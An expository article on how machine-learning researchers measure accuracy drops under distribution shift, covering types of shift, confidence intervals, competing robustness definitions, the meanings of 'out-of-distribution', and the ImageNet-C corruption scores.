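# Measuring how much accuracy falls under distribution shift: benchmarks, metrics and inconsistent terms

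## What it means to test a model under distribution shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution a machine-learning model's training data came from and the distribution of the data it is later tested or used on. For example, a diagnostic model may be used in a new hospital with different scanners and patients, or an image classifier trained on photographs may have to label drawings. Accuracy usually falls under such shifts. To measure the drop, researchers score the same model on two datasets, one like the training data and one unlike it, and compare the scores. Most of the difficulty lies in choosing the two datasets and knowing how far to trust the result.

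### The ordinary test and its limit

Most of this research concerns supervised learning, which starts from examples that pair an input $x$ (a photograph, say) with a label $y$ (the name of the object in it). Developers usually divide their examples at random into three sets. They fit the model to the training set and use the validation set to choose settings that training does not determine, such as the size of the network. They hold back the test set until the end, because a model can reach perfect accuracy on its training set by memorising it, which does not help it label a new photograph. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) calls the split into training and test data the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on.

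In the mathematical picture, every example is a random draw from a probability distribution $P(X,Y)$ over pairs of inputs and labels. Developers want to know the model's error on the whole of $P$,

$$\mathrm{err}_P(f)=\Pr_{(x,y)\sim P}\left(f(x)\neq y\right),$$

which is the probability that the model $f$ mislabels a fresh draw. Nobody can compute this exactly, since nobody has $P$ itself, only samples from it. So the error rate on the test set stands in for it. The assumption that a low test error means a similarly low error on future examples "underlies essentially all empirical evaluations in machine learning", as Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, put it.

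That assumption concerns future examples from $P$. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a random hold-out as a guarantee about average performance on further data from the training distribution. The guarantee does not cover any other distribution. In an example from the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a company wanted a roadside detector for self-driving cars and, to save money, added images from a game-rendering engine to its training data. The detector worked very well on test images from the same engine but failed badly in a real car. The engine had drawn every roadside with the same texture, and the detector had learned to recognize that texture. A random hold-out of rendered images could not expose the mistake, because the held-out images had the texture too.

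Accuracy on held-out data from the training distribution is called in-distribution (ID) accuracy, and accuracy on data from any other distribution is called out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. The company had measured ID accuracy but needed to measure OOD accuracy.

### Kinds of shift

$Q(X,Y)$ denotes the distribution of the new data, and a shift occurs whenever $P \neq Q$. A joint distribution factors as $P(X)\,P(Y\mid X)$ or as $P(Y)\,P(X\mid Y)$, and shifts are usually classified by which factor has changed.

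In covariate shift, the distribution of the input features, which statisticians call covariates, changes, but the rule that links inputs to labels does not. In symbols, $P(X)$ changes while $P(Y\mid X)$ stays the same. In the textbook's example, a classifier learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to classify cartoons, where a drawing of a cat still has the label "cat".

In label shift, the label frequencies $P(Y)$ change, but the distribution of inputs for each label, $P(X\mid Y)$, stays the same. During an epidemic, for example, many more patients have the disease, but it causes the same symptoms as before. The best diagnosis for a given cough can still change, because by Bayes' rule a change in $P(Y)$ generally changes $P(Y\mid X)$.

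Concept shift is a change in $P(Y\mid X)$, so the same input now has a different correct label. For example, Americans in different regions use different names for the same soft drink, so a model that learned the name used in one region will give the wrong name in another.

Two further kinds of shift are common in benchmarks. In one, the test data come from a new domain, such as a hospital or camera that contributed nothing to the training set. In the other, the proportions of subgroups change. Michel (2021), in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing*, writes the training distribution as a mixture $\alpha_1 P_1+\dots+\alpha_K P_K$ and the new one as $\beta_1 P_1+\dots+\beta_K P_K$, with the same components and new weights. Suppose a text classifier is right on 95 percent of American English and 75 percent of British English. It scores 93 percent on a test set that is nine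 tenths American and 85 percent on an even split, although its accuracy on each dialect is unchanged. Partly for this reason, datasets for subgroup shifts mostly focus on the worst group, while datasets for new domains mostly focus on the average over all the test data, a difference that Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) observe in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*.

Researchers use the term "concept shift" differently. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, lists "conditional shift" and "concept drift" as synonyms. Michel reserves the term for cases where $P(X)$ stays fixed. In *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues use it for the appearance of classes that were absent from the training set, such as when a classifier of cats and dogs receives a picture of a fox.

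Calling the move from photographs to cartoons a covariate shift assumes that $P(Y\mid X)$ has stayed the same, but a training distribution made only of photographs never produces a cartoon. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that the problem is more than a shortage of data, because a conditional probability has a definite value only where the distribution puts some mass. Elsewhere, $P(Y\mid X=x)$ can be anything, so the size of the concept shift is undefined there. They use entropic optimal transport to match new inputs with nearby training inputs, then compare the labels in each pair. This gives a number that can be estimated, but it depends on a choice about what counts as near. For most benchmarks, the name of the shift is best read as the designers' assumption. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, thinks the most common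 mistake in this area is to name a shift without checking that the supposedly stable part is stable.

### The basic quantity, and why it has no universal value

The cost of a shift to a given model is its error on $Q$ minus its error on $P$:

$$\Delta_{P\to Q}(f)=\mathrm{err}_Q(f)-\mathrm{err}_P(f).$$

Since accuracy is one minus error, this equals ID accuracy minus OOD accuracy, or the accuracy drop, in percentage points. A model with 76 percent ID accuracy and 64 percent OOD accuracy has a drop of 12 points. (The word "robustness" sometimes refers to this drop and sometimes to quite different quantities.)

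The drop in accuracy depends on both the model and $Q$. No model can have a small error under every $Q$. In the textbook's argument for this, the pictures of cats and dogs stay the same but all the labels are swapped. A model that was right on 95 percent of the pictures is then right on 5 percent. A model that does well after the swap must do badly before it, and one cannot tell from the pictures alone whether the labels have been swapped.

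Zhao also proves a result that is closer to practice than the case of swapped labels. Suppose some region $A$ of possible inputs has probability zero under $P$ and positive probability under $Q$. For example, $A$ might contain healthy elderly patients if the healthy volunteers in the training study were all students. Take two labelling rules that agree everywhere outside $A$ and give opposite answers inside it. Both rules fit the training data equally well, so a learner that sees only this data has to produce the same model under either rule. For each input in $A$, that model is wrong under one rule or the other. If 20 percent of the new inputs fall in $A$, the model's error is therefore at least 10 percent under one of the two rules, whatever the training method.

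Training still often carries over to new data because the actual $Q$ is related to $P$ in some helpful way. This is why Yu and colleagues argue that any claim about OOD performance must restrict the kind and degree of shift. A benchmark does this by fixing one or a few examples of $Q$, and a good score is evidence about performance on those distributions.

### A drop is an estimate

Both accuracies in the subtraction come from finite samples. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard formulas. If a model gets a fraction $a$ of $n$ independent test items right, the standard error of that fraction is

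$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}},$$

and a 95 percent confidence interval runs 1.96 standard errors either way. At 76 percent accuracy on 10,000 images the standard error is $\sqrt{0.76\times 0.24/10{,}000}$, or about 0.4 points, and the interval is about ±0.8 points. On 1,109 images the standard error is about 1.3 points and the interval about ±2.5. Both sizes occur in practice. Recht and colleagues collected 10,000 images for a new test set. The smaller figure is the number of videos in ImageNet-Vid-Robust, a test of image classifiers on video frames by Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019), in *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*. Precision grows only with the square root of $n$, so halving the error takes four times as many images.

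For a drop between two independent test sets, the variances add:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{drop}}=\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_P^2+\mathrm{SE}_Q^2}.$$

Suppose the model that falls from 76 to 64 percent is tested on 10,000 images in each set. The standard errors of the two accuracies are 0.43 and 0.48 points, so the standard error of the drop is 0.64 and the drop is 12 points with a 95 percent margin of 1.3. If the shifted set has only 1,109 images, its standard error rises to 1.44 and the margin to 2.9. Collecting more ID images would hardly reduce that margin, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the small shifted set. Shifted sets are often the smaller ones because their images have to be specially collected.

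The same arithmetic applies to gaps between models. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such comparisons, a 2-point gap on a few thousand items is frequently within the noise. The comparison can be more precise when both models take the same test. They tend to fail on the same items, so Miller recommends computing the difference item by item, which cancels the noise they share.

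Independence can also fail between the two halves of a drop. Shankar and colleagues score each classifier first on one frame from every video and then on the worst of the similar frames close to it. A standard network went from 67.5 to 52.5 percent. Treating the two scores as independent would give a 95 percent interval of about ±4.0 points around the 15-point drop. But the frames come from the same videos, so the scores are almost certainly correlated, and the error formula gains a third term:

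$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{drop}}=\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_P^2+\mathrm{SE}_Q^2-2r\,\mathrm{SE}_P\,\mathrm{SE}_Q},$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the two scores on the same video. With $r=0.5$, for illustration, the interval would shrink to about ±2.9.

Dependence within a single test set has the opposite effect, making the simple formula understate the standard error. DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may miss several questions at once. Miller computed a standard error of 1.34 points when accounting for this grouping and 0.44 points when ignoring it. The simple formula can also understate the standard error for a medical test set with thousands of scans from a handful of hospitals.

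These formulas all treat the model as fixed, but training is also random, and under shift that randomness can matter more than the sampling does. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image network, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that sets the initial weights and the order of the data. On ordinary ImageNet test images they averaged 75.9 percent with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, so their ID accuracy was nearly identical. On heavily pixelated versions of the images they averaged 19.7 percent with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Two teams using the same training procedure could easily report drops 3 points apart, and a larger test set would not remove the difference.

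Finally, the ID figure may itself be too high. Developers who consult a test set again and again end up choosing models that happen to suit its particular images. Recht and colleagues therefore split the gap between an old test set $S$, from distribution $D$, and a new one $S'$, from $D'$, into parts. With the signs arranged so that a fall in accuracy is positive, and $L$ for the error rate, the split is

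$$L_{S'}-L_S=(L_D-L_S)+(L_{D'}-L_D)+(L_{S'}-L_{D'}).$$

The first bracket is the effect of tuning to the old test set plus that set's sampling error, the middle one is the effect of the shift, and the last is the sampling error of the new set. For a single model, the measured drop does not show how much of it came from tuning and how much from the shift.

### Two questions for any reported drop

The size of an accuracy drop depends on the ID figure used for comparison. The 50 networks averaged 25.9 percent on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings and positions. Subtracting that from their 75.9 percent on ImageNet gives a drop of 50 points, but this is a poor comparison because the two datasets have only 113 classes in common. D'Amour and colleagues compared against ImageNet images from those 113 classes instead. Even with matching classes, the drop doesn't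 show whether the new images are simply harder for any model, including one trained on images like them.

The drop in accuracy also depends on the type of shift. When D'Amour and colleagues altered the brightness of the test images as strongly as the benchmark allows, the same networks lost about 15 points of accuracy, compared with about 67 when they altered the contrast.

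## The competing terms and the quantities they stand for

Lohn (2020) observed in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* that researchers who measure accuracy under distribution shift had not settled on a vocabulary. Some wrote of "OOD robustness", some of "OOD generalization" and some of "robustness to distributional shift". Others used no term to distinguish OOD from in-distribution performance. Lohn contrasted them with researchers who study adversarial examples, who largely agree on terms and goals. Adversarial examples are inputs that an attacker has altered, usually imperceptibly, to make a model fail, and Lohn considered them a special case of OOD inputs.

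Lohn cites six papers for this complaint. Their authors disagree about what to measure as well as what to call it.

### What the six papers measured

For "OOD robustness", Lohn cites *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (2020) by Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues, who split the term into the ability to generalise to OOD examples and the ability to detect them. To measure generalisation, they trained language models on one kind of text and tested them on another. For example, they trained BERT on transcripts of telephone calls to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It scored 81.4 percent on other telephone calls, 80.8 percent on face-to-face conversations and 82.3 percent on letters.

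Researchers measured detection by giving classifiers of film reviews some texts that were not film reviews, such as newsgroup posts about motorcycles, and checking whether the classifiers were less confident about them. The score is a false alarm rate, the share of film reviews that a system would wrongly flag if it were strict enough to catch 95 percent of the other texts. When tested with the newsgroup posts, older models had false alarm rates of about 100 percent. The score does not depend on accuracy, because a post about motorcycles has no correct label as a film review.

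For "OOD generalization", Lohn cites Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*. One of their test sets, ImageNet-R, has 30,000 paintings, cartoons, toys and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes. For each model they report the error on ordinary photographs of the same classes (ID error), the error on the renditions (OOD error), and the gap between the two. A standard ResNet-50 had errors of 7.9 and 63.9 percent, a gap of 56.0 points. In their discussion, they judge methods sometimes by the OOD error and sometimes by the gap. They call their own training method, DeepAugment, the best single method because it has an OOD error of 57.8 percent, but they fault self-attention, a change to the network's design, for widening the gap. Self-attention lowered the OOD error from 63.9 to 63.2 percent, but the gap grew to 56.2 points because the ID error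 fell slightly more.

The two papers that Lohn lists under "robustness to distributional shift" have less in common. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, studied whether a model's confidence remains a good guide to its accuracy under shift. Besides accuracy, they report the expected calibration error. To compute it, one sorts the $N$ predictions into $S$ bins by confidence and averages the difference between accuracy and confidence over the bins:

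$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{s=1}^{S}\frac{|B_s|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_s)-\mathrm{conf}(B_s)\bigr|,$$

where $B_s$ is the set of predictions in bin $s$. If a model is 90 percent confident about 100 images and right about 60 of them, that bin has a gap of 30 points. A model can lose a lot of accuracy and still have a low calibration error, as long as its confidence falls too. When Ovadia and colleagues rotated handwritten digits or moved them sideways, they found the methods hard to tell apart by accuracy. They still called one method "significantly more robust to dataset shift", because it gave better probability estimates and was less confident overall. On ordinary digits it had the lowest accuracy of all the methods.

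Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, did not use a separate shifted test set at all. They divide ordinary held-out data into groups and ask how high the error could go if the proportions of the groups changed, within a limit $\delta$. For one way of measuring the change, and if $\delta$ is not too large, the answer is

$$R_{\text{worst}}=R+\sqrt{\delta}\,\sqrt{\sum_z p(z)\,(R_z-R)^2},$$

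where $R$ is the ordinary error rate, $R_z$ is the error rate on group $z$, and $p(z)$ is that group's share of the data. Take two equally large groups with error rates of 10 and 30 percent, and let $\delta=0.5$. The ordinary error is 20 percent and the worst-case error is 27.1 percent. A robust model, in this sense, is one that does about equally well on every group. On a dataset called *adult*, ordinary training gave an ordinary error of 15.3 percent and a worst-case error of 30.4 percent. Their own method gave 18.7 and 19.1 percent.

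Hu and colleagues also prove that, without the groups, this definition of robustness to shift ranks classifiers just as ID accuracy does, except where the worst-case error has already reached 100 percent. Without groups, the worst case can put extra weight on individual examples, and that weight goes to the ones the classifier gets wrong. Every mistake counts the same, so the worst-case error depends only on the total share of mistakes.

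Lohn cites his last two papers as examples that use no distinguishing term, but he is wrong about one. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Lopes and colleagues, 2019) uses the phrase "robustness to distributional shift" in the first sentence of its abstract, and it reports accuracy on clean and altered images separately. Lohn's description better fits *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018), which mostly uses the word "distortions", though it also reports accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images and distorted images separately.

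Geirhos and colleagues repainted ImageNet photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that surface texture no longer revealed the class. They trained one ResNet-50 on the photographs and another on the repainted images, and counted an answer as correct if the right class was among the network's top five guesses. The network trained on photographs scored 92.9 percent on photographs and 16.4 percent on repainted images, a drop of 76.5 points. The network trained on repainted images scored 79.0 percent on repainted images and 82.6 percent on photographs, a drop of minus 3.6 points. It did better out of distribution than in distribution, presumably because photographs are easier to recognise.

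The papers Lohn sampled support his complaint about terms well. He also complains that some papers do not distinguish ID from OOD performance. One of them does not distinguish the two in its wording, but it does in its results.

### Deep Speech 2 and the boundary of the training data

Lohn also gives an example of the kind of measurement he wants to see more of. Deep Speech 2 was a speech recogniser from the Chinese company Baidu, and its developers tested a single trained model on many kinds of speech. Their measure was the word error rate: the number of words one would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the transcript, divided by the number of words actually spoken. They also paid people to transcribe the same recordings. *Deep Speech 2* (2015) gives these results for English:

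| Test set | Type of speech | Model's word error rate (%) | Human word error rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WSJ eval '92 | Read | 3.60 | 5.03 |
| WSJ eval '93 | Read | 4.98 | 8.08 |
| LibriSpeech test-clean | Read | 5.33 | 5.83 |
| LibriSpeech test-other | Read | 13.25 | 12.69 |
| VoxForge American-Canadian | Accented | 7.55 | 4.85 |
| VoxForge Commonwealth | Accented | 13.56 | 8.15 |
| VoxForge European | Accented | 17.55 | 12.76 |
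| VoxForge Indian | Accented | 22.44 | 22.15 |
| CHiME clean | Control without noise | 3.34 | 3.46 |
| CHiME real | Real noise | 21.79 | 11.84 |
| CHiME simulated | Added noise | 45.05 | 31.33 |

Lohn cites the conference version of the paper, and his figures differ from these by up to 2.5 points. He concludes that the model is less robust than people to accents and noise, but that its performance declines gradually and by a comparable amount.

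The training data do not fit a clean split in which read speech is in-distribution and the rest is OOD, so subtracting one error rate from another does not clearly measure a drop. The model was trained on 11,940 hours of English speech, including 80 hours from the Wall Street Journal corpus (WSJ) and 960 hours from LibriSpeech, so the read test sets do come from sources in the training data. But the developers also attribute the improvement over their previous system on accented speech partly to "more accented training data", and they mixed background noise into a randomly chosen 40 percent of the training recordings to make the model more robust to noise.

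Lohn warns that the training set may have contained Indian accents like those in the test, and that the simulated noise may be of the same type as the noise in training. If the training set did contain such accents, the Indian test set represents a subgroup of the training mixture, perhaps one with a small weight, rather than a new domain. Its error rate of 22.44 percent then measures how well the model learned that subgroup. The developers describe the accent results as partly a measure of the breadth and quality of their training data.

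The human transcribers' error rate on Indian accents was 22.15 percent, almost the same as the model's. The recordings may be hard for anyone, or the transcribers, like the model, may have had less exposure to Indian accents, since most of them lived in the United States. The table doesn't have enough information to tell these explanations apart.

The CHiME sets allow a much better comparison, because the control consists of the same sentences read by the same speakers without noise. Real noise raised the model's error rate by 18.5 points and the human rate by 8.4. Lohn's table omits the control, so noisy speech can at best be compared there with other sentences by other speakers. Even the comparison with the control measures the effect of noise, which is not necessarily the effect of OOD data. The simulated noise produced the highest error rate of all, although it may have been close to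 the noise in training.

### Four definitions of a robust model

Suppose the boundary is clear and everyone agrees on the two accuracies. Model A scores 80 percent in distribution and 75 percent out of distribution, and Model B scores 90 and 76 percent. Researchers have used at least four definitions of robustness that could be used to decide which model is more robust.

| Definition of robustness | Model A | Model B | More robust |
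|---|---|---|---|
| High OOD accuracy | 75% | 76% | B |
| Small accuracy drop | 5 points | 14 points | A |
| High retention ratio | 0.94 | 0.84 | A |
| At least 75% ID accuracy, with at least 90% of it kept | Yes | No | A |

B is better by the first definition and A by the other three. B's 1-point lead, 76 percent to 75, is too small to establish with a test set of ordinary size. With 10,000 OOD images, the simple formula for independent scores gives a 95 percent margin of about 1.2 points on that difference. The two drops differ by 9 points, far more than the margin on that difference, which is about 1.5 points if the ID test set is equally large.

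Still, anyone who had to use one of these models should probably choose B. If a fraction $s$ of the inputs in use come from the shifted distribution and the rest from the original one, A has an accuracy of $80-5s$ percent and B has $90-14s$ percent, which is higher for every $s$ between 0 and 1. A's smaller drop makes its ID accuracy a better predictor of its accuracy in use, which matters to someone who can test only on ID data.

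The drop and the retention ratio agree here, but they can disagree. The ratio equals one minus the drop divided by ID accuracy, so the same drop lowers the ratio less when ID accuracy is higher. A model that goes from 50 to 45 percent has a smaller drop than one that goes from 90 to 83 percent, but its ratio is also lower, at 0.90 compared with 0.92. Both measures can also make a model that has learned nothing look robust. A model that guesses at random among ten equally common classes scores about 10 percent on any test set, so its drop is about zero and its ratio is about one.

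The fourth definition excludes such models by requiring high ID accuracy. In *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models*, a study of image classifiers, Feuer, Joshi and Hegde (2022) call a model "OOD-robust" if it reaches 75 percent accuracy on ImageNet and keeps at least 90 percent of its ImageNet accuracy under shift, without any retraining of its internal features. They calculate the share kept by dividing the model's average accuracy on several shifted test sets by its accuracy on ImageNet.

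Two of their models closely resemble A and B. One is a large version of CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million images with accompanying text. The other is Noisy Student, which learned partly from labels produced by another network. On five test sets with natural shifts, CLIP averages 72.4 percent and Noisy Student 71.3 percent. But on ImageNet, CLIP scores 76.2 percent and Noisy Student 88.3 percent. CLIP therefore keeps about 95 percent of its ImageNet accuracy and Noisy Student keeps 81 percent, and only CLIP counts as robust.

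CLIP passes the 75 percent requirement by little more than a percentage point. Its performance also varies widely around the average. Its accuracy on drawings is 78 percent of its ImageNet accuracy, but on ImageNet-R the figure is 115 percent, which is possible partly because ImageNet-R has 200 classes and ImageNet has 1,000.

Methods meant to improve robustness produce the same disagreements. Yin and colleagues trained networks in several ways on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, and tested them on clean images and on images altered in 15 ways, such as with blur, fog or noise. The drops and ratios below are calculated from the networks' accuracies.

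| Training method | Clean images | Altered images | Drop | Retention ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.3% | 77.3% | 19.0 | 0.80 |
| Random noise added | 93.7% | 82.9% | 10.8 | 0.89 |
| Adversarial examples | 87.3% | 81.0% | 6.3 | 0.93 |
| AutoAugment (varied alterations) | 96.9% | 86.1% | 10.8 | 0.89 |

Adversarial training has the smallest drop and the highest ratio, and it is the only method here that would pass Feuer and colleagues' test. However, AutoAugment is more accurate than adversarial training on both clean and altered images. AutoAugment is also about three points more accurate than training with random noise on both kinds of image, but the two methods have the same drop, so comparing their drops does not show the improvement.

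Adversarial training is more accurate than ordinary training on altered images but nine points less accurate on clean ones. By the same arithmetic as for A and B, it is the better choice only if more than about 71 percent of the inputs are altered. Yin and colleagues also compute a score that compares each network with the ordinary one, alteration by alteration. Lower scores are better, and adversarial training does worse than ordinary training, at 108 against 100. On ImageNet-R, too, adversarial training had the smallest gap of the methods tested, 43.5 points, but the highest OOD error, 68.6 percent.

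A fifth definition, effective robustness, compares a model's OOD accuracy with the OOD accuracy of ordinary models that have the same ID accuracy. These four numbers are not enough to rank A and B by effective robustness, because the comparison needs results from many other models.

### What counts as out-of-distribution

The term "OOD" has at least two meanings. In research on generalisation, OOD data usually belong to the classes the model has learned but look different from the training data, such as a cartoon of a cat. In research on detection, they usually belong to none of those classes. Ovadia and colleagues use both kinds and distinguish between them. They tested models trained on CIFAR-10, which contains animals and vehicles, on blurred and noisy CIFAR-10 images, and then on photographs of house numbers, which they call completely OOD. Accuracy can't be measured on the house numbers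 because none of the ten possible answers is right, so they examined the models' confidence instead, which should ideally be low.

The two kinds of test require opposite behaviour. A good model should label a blurred cat "cat", but when shown a house number it should decline to answer or at least show great uncertainty. A system that rejected everything unfamiliar could have an excellent detection score but be useless on blurred cats. A buyer therefore learns little from a claim of good "OOD performance" without knowing which kind of data the developers used.

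The names for these two kinds of data also overlap with other terms. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out of Distribution Detection* (2023) divides OOD samples into two kinds and uses "distribution shift" only for the kind in which $P(Y\mid X)$ stays the same, although elsewhere it is the general term. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2024), in *ImageNet-OOD*, call OOD detection "notoriously ill-defined". In their account, earlier researchers tried to detect new classes, while more recent ones argue for detecting failures and so include shifted images whose labels have not changed.

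A monitor that detects failures can flag different inputs from one that detects unfamiliar data. Suppose a classifier labels a foggy street correctly and an ordinary one wrongly. A monitor for unfamiliar inputs should flag the foggy street, while a monitor for failures should flag the ordinary one. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, favour detecting failures in safety-critical systems and propose to judge monitors by how well they discard incorrect predictions. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, make a related criticism of a popular family of detectors, which rely on the uncertainty or internal features of a classifier trained only on the ID classes. Such a classifier has learned to tell those classes apart, which is a different task from recognising that an input belongs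 to none of them.

One could go further and call data OOD whenever a model's accuracy on them falls below some threshold. This would suit an engineer who only wants to know where a system stops working, but accuracy on OOD data would then be low by definition, so measuring it would be circular. The label would also depend on the model. With a threshold of 75.5 percent, the shifted test set in the example above would be OOD for A but not for B. The letters BERT was tested on would not be OOD either, although BERT had trained only on telephone calls for that task.

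Farquhar and Gal (2022), in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, criticise the standard definition, under which any difference in distribution makes data OOD. They distinguish four types: transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions. Going by the names, blurred photographs would be a transformed distribution, letters in place of telephone calls a related one, and classes outside the training set a complement. The name "synthetic" may confuse readers, because many researchers use "synthetic shift" for blurred and noisy photographs, which seem to fit the transformed type better.

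Sorting data into types leaves open how far a test set must be from the training data to count as OOD. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) uses a graded scale for language models that learn to transform strings of letters. In one example, the first transformation replaces each letter with the one thirteen places later in the alphabet, so APPL becomes NCCY. The second moves the first letter to the end, giving CCYN. A test is in-distribution if it uses the same transformations as training, and OOD if it uses none of them. The two grades in between are "compositional" and "partially out of distribution". The latter covers sequences that are new as a whole but contain some transformations from training. Under the broad definition that Farquhar and Gal criticise, such a test would be OOD, so one paper could report as OOD performance what another reports as partial OOD performance.

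### Whether printing the numbers is enough

Loose terminology can be defended as harmless when a paper reports ID and OOD accuracy for every model, because readers can then ignore the word "robust" and compute the drop, the ratio or the threshold test themselves. Yin and colleagues' table, for example, supports all of the comparisons above, including some that they did not make.

This defence works only if papers report the right numbers. Readers cannot convert a false alarm rate or a calibration error into an accuracy. They cannot tell from an average over several test sets that a model did well on cartoons and badly on sketches. Without the noise-free control, they cannot tell from the CHiME results how much the noise worsened recognition. They also could not have learned how much Indian-accented speech was in Baidu's training data from word error rates, however many the researchers had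 reported.

Loose terms also mislead people who read only titles. Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022) begin by accepting the result of the earlier paper by Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues, although their title, *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness*, appears to contradict it. Their own experiments, on ten models, concern exposure to noisy data, where pretrained Transformers gave less robust representations than older kinds of model. They conclude that an "increase in generalization does not necessarily increase robustness". That sentence is hard to make sense of if one uses the terms as Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues do, because they treat generalisation to OOD examples as one half of OOD robustness. Someone looking for evidence on whether pretraining improves robustness who read only the titles would count the two papers as opposing evidence.

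Farquhar and Gal worry that people similarly mistake progress in limited cases for progress on OOD data in general. They offer a template for stating the scope of the shift that researchers considered. For Deep Speech 2, a useful statement would give the training hours for each accent and describe the noise that the developers added. Readers could then decide which rows of the table are OOD results.

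## ImageNet-C: scoring errors on corrupted images

For several years, the usual test of image classifiers under synthetic shift was ImageNet-C, a collection of artificially damaged photographs. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced it with two scores. Mean corruption error reflects how many mistakes a model makes on damaged images, and relative mean corruption error reflects how much accuracy it loses because of the damage. For the networks of the time, one score often showed progress when the other did not.

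### Fifteen corruptions at five severities

Hendrycks and Dietterich started with ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and wrote programs that imitate common kinds of damage, which they call corruptions.

| Category | Corruption types |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression |

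ImageNet-C contains 75 altered copies of the ImageNet validation set, one for each of 15 corruption types at five severities, for a total of 3.75 million images. Where possible, the corruption also varies between images at the same severity. For example, each foggy image has its own fog cloud.

A corrupted image keeps its original label, so the design assumes a covariate shift. Each corrupted image also has a clean original, much as the noisy sentences in the CHiME speech test have noise-free versions. The corrupted images therefore can't be harder than the clean ones for an unrelated reason, such as containing more unusual objects.

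Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the 15 corruptions, and to disclose it if they do. They supply four extra types for tuning, such as spatter on the lens. But Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that most of the 15 are no longer out-of-distribution for models trained on web images, because those images already include blur and compression artefacts. Some papers still report results on the benchmark, including *DINOv3* (2025), which presents an image model trained without labels.

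### Two scores with AlexNet as the yardstick

Let $E_{s,c}^f$ be the error rate of model $f$ on corruption type $c$ at severity $s$. The corruption error for that type is

$$\mathrm{CE}_c^f=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}.$$

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the mean of the 15 corruption errors, usually multiplied by 100. Hendrycks and Dietterich divide by the errors of AlexNet, a network from 2012, so AlexNet has an mCE of 100 by definition. They write that "any baseline will do", and they use one because some corruptions are harder than others. Averaged over severities, AlexNet's error is 88.6 percent with Gaussian noise but only 56.5 percent with changed brightness.

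The relative corruption error subtracts each model's error on clean images first:

$$\text{Relative CE}_c^f=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E_{s,c}^f-E_{\text{clean}}^f\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}-E_{\text{clean}}^{\text{AlexNet}}\right)}.$$

The relative mCE divides the model's accuracy drop by AlexNet's for each of the 15 corruption types, then averages the ratios. The original formula is ambiguous because it has no brackets. *DFM-X* (2023) prints it with brackets, and the published results fit only the bracketed version.

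ResNet-50 has a clean error of 23.9 percent, compared with 43.5 for AlexNet. With Gaussian noise its error rises to 70.9 percent, so its corruption error is $70.9/88.6=0.80$. Its relative corruption error is

$$\frac{70.9-23.9}{88.6-43.5}=\frac{47.0}{45.1}=1.04.$$

So ResNet-50 makes a fifth fewer mistakes than AlexNet on noisy images, but noise reduces its accuracy slightly more. The table gives the same calculation for two other corruptions. ResNet-50's error rates on single corruptions are calculated from its corruption errors.

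| Images | AlexNet error | ResNet-50 error | Corruption error | Relative corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 43.5% | 23.9% | | |
| Gaussian noise | 88.6% | 70.9% | 80 | 104 |
| Fog | 81.9% | 54.1% | 66 | 79 |
| Elastic distortion | 64.6% | 54.9% | 85 | 146 |
| Mean of all 15 types | 78.9% | 60.8% | 76.7 | 105.0 |

*Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (2020) reports that ResNet-50's average accuracy on ImageNet-C is 39.2 percent, which gives the 60.8 percent error rate in the last row. That is about 16 points lower than the mCE of 76.7, which is easy to mistake for an error rate.

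### When the two scores disagree

Hendrycks and Dietterich report both scores for a series of networks:

| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 84.7 | 103.9 |
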